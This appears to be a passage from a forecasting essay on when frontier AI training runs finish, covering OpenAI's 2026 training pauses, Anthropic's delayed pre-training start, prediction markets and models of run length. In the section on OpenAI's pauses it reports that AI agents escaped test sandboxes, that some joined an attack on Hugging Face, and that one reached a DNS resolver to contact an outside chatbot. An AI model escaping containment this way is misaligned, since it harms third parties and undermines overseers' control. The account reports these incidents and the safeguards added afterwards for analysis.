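Of the announced dates, only BLOOM's was for the end of training, and the team met it. This was easier because the team had announced a month-long range and could choose how many tokens to process. Altman's forecasts for GPT-5 were also easy to meet because they were given in "months". The model came out almost six months after his first post and about four months after the revised one.

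Six cases are too few to show how often dates slip, particularly since missed dates get more news coverage than kept ones. The causes are more informative. Only DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's chips would clearly have shown up in throughput or ETTR. Meta's engineers reportedly had a model that worked but had not improved enough, and OpenAI needed time to combine GPT-5's parts and find the chips to serve it, so even a perfect ETA for the end of pre-training would not have predicted either delay.

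Astra had no public release date when OpenAI slowed its development on 7 August. Axios called the timing of the release unclear, although a White House official referred to the company's "plans to delay the release". 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, lists GPT-6.2 Astra among OpenAI's released models in November. Without a planned date from before the slowdown, outsiders can't calculate how many days the release was delayed. The answer also depends on what counts as a release, since Fortune reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

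### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, both times after AI agents escaped the sandboxes (isolated environments) where it was testing them. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the first escape was discovered on 20 July. Thousands of agents had left their sandbox, and hundreds took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

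OpenAI's own account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), appeared on 18 August. OpenAI first stopped its strongest models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting that work resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Kahn places this pause in late July, so it was probably over by the time the public heard of it.

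In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention a pause in pre-training. Pre-training and reinforcement learning carry different risks, because a model may run code and use tools during reinforcement learning but only predicts the next token during pre-training.

The same account includes a second delay with no end date. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run remained on hold while the company used smaller-scale training and evaluations to check how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. An outsider who read only about the two-week pause would have missed this potentially longer delay.

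The next escape came on 20 September. An agent that was supposed to have no internet access found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the system with further simulated attacks. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story, training resumed on 1 October, so this pause lasted at most 11 days. (The story gives 2 September as the date of the escape, probably a misprint, since Kahn's article from 26 September places it on the previous weekend.)

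OpenAI described the new safeguards in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, 22 days after it had resumed training. A forecaster relying on the company's announcements could have assumed in mid-October that training was still paused.

Some of the delay continues after the restart. OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in reinforcement learning, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored model. If the monitoring shared a fixed cluster with training, and the whole campaign consisted of monitored work, a four-week campaign like Beam's would take 33.6 days. The real increase would be smaller, because the chips also spend time updating the model. An ETA based on the rate measured after the restart would include this slowdown.

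### A late start is different from an interruption

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and the security protecting its weights (its parameters) from theft. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

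StanislavKrym's title calls this a pause, but Amodei describes a run that had not begun. The difference matters for the calculation:

$$\text{finishing date} = \text{start date} + \text{running time} + \text{pauses}$$

A late start delays the finishing date by the same amount and doesn't change the length of the run. Before the run starts, it has processed no tokens, so forecasters have no speed to extrapolate from. An interrupted run has a speed, a token count and a checkpoint from which its engineers can resume almost exactly where they stopped.

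The usual ETAs are misleading during an interruption. On day 60 of the invented run, the naive ETA is 82 more days, although the repaired machines need only 71. If the company then stops the run for two weeks, an ETA based on the most recent day's speed becomes infinite because that speed is zero. The naive ETA rises to about 101 days because the idle days lower the average speed. When training resumes at the same speed as before the stop, the run still needs 71 days, so the correct finishing date is exactly two weeks later.

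Nobody could have predicted either event from measurements of speed. On day 59 the invented run's throughput and failure rate are the same whether or not managers stop it the next day. The reason for stopping may not involve the model itself. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, yet many Astra workloads stayed paused until the company could move them to more secure systems.

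A forecaster has to add the possibility of a pause as a separate assumption. A one-in-four chance of a two-week pause makes the average finishing date 3.5 days later but barely changes the most likely one. That probability is hard to estimate. OpenAI's two pauses within three months came from related weaknesses at a single company, so they are weak evidence of how often pauses happen elsewhere.

Some future delays may be easier to plan for. 机器之心 reports an idea from Amodei that companies should wait a number of days after training a strong new model before using it for AI research, and a planner can put a fixed wait in the schedule. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that would be harder to schedule around. Companies would set common limits based partly on pre-training loss, and each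 company would cross a limit only once its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone. Its start dates would then depend on safety research, which has no measure of progress comparable to tokens per second.

Outsiders also can't easily check whether a late start is a real delay. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pre-training some models and be moving on to post-training, as it would between any two runs. Figures Anthropic published four days later are consistent with this. According to 机器之心, an internal model from November had a pre-training loss of 0.225, compared with 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, so Anthropic had evidently completed at least one new pre-training run in 2026 that the public had not seen. But a company can finish one run and still start the next later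 than planned. Another reader replied that a false announcement would probably produce a whistleblower. The public doesn't have Anthropic's earlier schedule, so it has to rely on Amodei's word for the six weeks.

### Betting on release dates

Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi offer outsiders another estimate. Traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if a company releases a model by a stated date, so a price of 20 cents implies a chance of roughly 20%. Prices for several dates together give a distribution. If contracts for the end of March, June and September trade at 20, 50 and 80 cents, the implied median release date is the end of June, and the implied chance of a release between July and September is 30%.

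These prices reflect when traders expect a release, so a forecaster can't use them to estimate when pre-training will end without guessing how long the later stages take. Contracts can also define a release differently, so a launch like Astra's, with the strongest cybersecurity features restricted to a few partners, could settle one contract and leave another open.

Published accuracy figures for prediction markets usually pool questions about politics, sport and prices, so they are weak evidence about AI release dates. Measuring accuracy on release dates alone would also take more models than it might seem. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the model in the example slips to October, all three contracts fail, and the average score is

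$$\frac{0.2^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.8^2}{3} = 0.31$$

That score is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%, but all three errors came from the same delay, so they aren't independent. An analyst with 60 contracts on 12 models has at most 12 independent tests, and fewer if a chip shortage delayed several models at once.

People with inside knowledge may also trade. Their trades should make prices more accurate in the last days before a launch, when staff know the date, but help much less months earlier, when the company's own estimate may be wrong. A fair test would therefore score forecasts separately by how far ahead traders made them. Outsiders can also start from how late earlier models were. Planners use this approach, called the reference-class method, for roads and railways.

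### How long a run can usefully be

To forecast when training will end, an outsider needs a start date and a typical length. Epoch AI gives durations of 95 days for GPT-4 and 89 days for Llama 3.1-405B, which suggest that pre-training takes about three months. *The Longest Training Run* (2022), also from Epoch AI, argues for an upper limit of 14 or 15 months, because a longer run would produce a worse model than one that started later with better chips and methods.

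The argument takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and starts $T$ years before it. The technology available at the start determines the run's speed, and technology improves at a continuous rate $g$ per year. Starting earlier gives more time but a slower run, so the useful work done by the deadline is proportional to

$$E(T) = T\,e^{-gT}$$

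The derivative, $(1 - gT)\,e^{-gT}$, is zero when $T = 1/g$. If technology makes training 2.3 times as efficient each year, $g$ is the natural logarithm of 2.3, or about 0.83, and the best length is about 14 months. If efficiency improves fourfold each year, the best length is just under nine months.

This is an upper limit on how long a run should sensibly last, and it predicts actual lengths poorly. With 2.3-fold progress, a 95-day run does 47% of the useful work of the ideal run, and a six-month run does 75%. Many developers would accept that loss to have a model earlier or to free the chips for another attempt.

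One reply is that a run need not keep the technology it started with. ByteDance's engineers sped up their mixture-of-experts run by 58% in a month by installing new code at restarts. Suppose a run can adopt a share $f$ of all later progress while it is under way. Repeating the calculation gives

$$T = \frac{-\ln(1-f)}{f\,g}$$

If the developer adopts half of all progress, the best length is 1.39 times as long, or about 20 months in the first example. New code is easier to adopt than a new generation of chips or a new model design, so $f$ is probably well below one. A 20-month run would still be unattractive, because the developer would have to wait that long to find out whether the design was any good.

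By the same reasoning, a late start would delay the finish by less than it delays the start. If Anthropic's methods kept improving at 2.3-fold a year during the six-week delay, the run would be about 10% faster from the start. A 100-day run would then take 91 days, and the model would be ready 33 days late instead of 42. Anthropic could also use the gain to train a better model and accept the full delay. The gain may be smaller, since some staff who would normally improve training methods may be working on security and alignment.

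### Durations inferred from computing

When a company doesn't publish a training run's duration, outsiders often estimate it by dividing an estimate of the total number of operations by the cluster's speed. In December 2026 two Anthropic executives gave a reason to distrust such figures. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, the chief architect, made the same point on X, 机器之心 reports, and added that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far fewer. These included some that advanced the state of the art.

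Suppose an outsider assumes that a model takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 1,000 trillion operations per second and an MFU of 40%. The outsider would estimate that the run takes 87 days. If the true total is 10²⁶, the run takes 29 days on the same chips, and if it is 5 × 10²⁵, about two weeks, so in both cases the six-week delay would be longer than the run.

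The total may also cover more than one stage. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic's figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, so pre-training alone must have used less. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" allows for the largest Claude models to exceed 10²⁶. A forecaster therefore can't apply the correction to every model, and the next large run could easily be an exception.

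Anthropic had previously corrected a writer whose note appears in Willison (2025), saying that Sonnet 3.7 was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. The statement about future models gave outsiders a reason to raise their estimates for them.

The correction doesn't show that the runs were short, because outsiders may have overestimated the number of chips, the MFU or the number of days, and they can't tell which from the total. The reasoning is circular if someone first calculated the total operations by assuming a three-month run, since dividing that total by the cluster's speed will return three months. It is safer to calculate the duration for several plausible cluster sizes and totals, and to give more weight to a dated statement that training has started or ended.

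A company's spending on chips is also a poor guide to the length of its final run. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning all need large amounts of it. A developer can keep a large cluster busy all year and use only a small part of that time to train any one model.

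### What one late run means for AI progress

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress with the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by about 30% in six weeks. If every developer fell six weeks behind, the longest time horizon on any given date would be about 23% below the trend.

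A delay at one company should have a smaller effect, because the trend follows the best models from any developer. If a rival has a comparable model ready three weeks after Anthropic's original date, the best available model is only three weeks late. It is the full six weeks late only if no rival catches up in that time. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

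Anthropic's published scores suggest the gap may be shorter than that. They use its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. 机器之心 gives 179.4 for Fable 5.2 and 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's best internal model rose from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November, or about five points every six weeks. At that pace, Anthropic would miss out on more points during the delay than its three-point lead among released models, so OpenAI could well move ahead before the late model appears. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. Both companies also have stronger unreleased models.

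Suppose there is an even chance that the late model would have been the best in the world on its original date, and that in this case a rival closes the gap after three weeks on average. The expected delay to the best available model is then a week and a half, or about a tenth of a doubling, which is too little to noticeably change a forecast of a milestone several years away.

A delay in pre-training may matter even less because capability also comes from later stages. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost identical pre-training losses, but 机器之心 reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 142.5 for o1. GPT-4.5, whose ETA was once two years, had a lower loss than both but scored only 137. OpenAI's o3, with a loss close to GPT-4o's, reached 149. Reinforcement learning can therefore continue the capability trend while a pre-training run is late. By the same reasoning, each day of OpenAI's two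 pauses may have set back progress more than each day of Anthropic's late start, because the pauses stopped reinforcement learning.

The trend in AI capabilities already reflects past delays. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. The data run to at least November 2025, so the faster period includes GPT-4.5's slow start and Behemoth's missed dates. A forecaster who extends this trend and then subtracts six weeks for every late model counts ordinary delays twice. Delays are a reason to expect slower progress only if they are longer or more common than before.

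Anthropic's announcement could still be evidence of a wider change. Unlike a fault in one company's cluster, a decision to slow down for safety may have causes that also affect its rivals, such as public pressure or new laws. Amodei wants the slowdown to spread. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects stopping AI development but calls for legislation that would govern its pace.

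The size of this effect depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand. Suppose a forecaster saw a 10% chance of an industry-wide slowdown that would delay the forecast date by six months, and thinks the announcement is three times as likely if such a slowdown is coming than if it isn't. The probability of a slowdown rises to 25%, which moves the average forecast date back by about four weeks. In this example, the announcement affects the forecast more as evidence about other companies than through the delay to the one model. A hardware fault that delayed the same run by six weeks would not add those four weeks, because it isn't evidence of an industry-wide slowdown.

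However, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly with the help of AI, according to ABC News. If that continued, the company would make up six weeks of progress at last year's pace in three weeks.

The first releases of 2027 won't settle the matter, because Anthropic can release models it has already trained, and a model that starts pre-training in January still needs post-training and tests. Anthropic's public progress may therefore look normal for months after the delay. How companies use their chips in the meantime is a better sign. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving computing away from research that makes models more capable. They roughly estimate that doing so from January 2027, with a 15% cap, would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration driven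 by AI doing AI research) by a year. A late start on one run slows progress much less than a lasting cut of that kind, because it leaves the same chips free for experiments and reinforcement learning.
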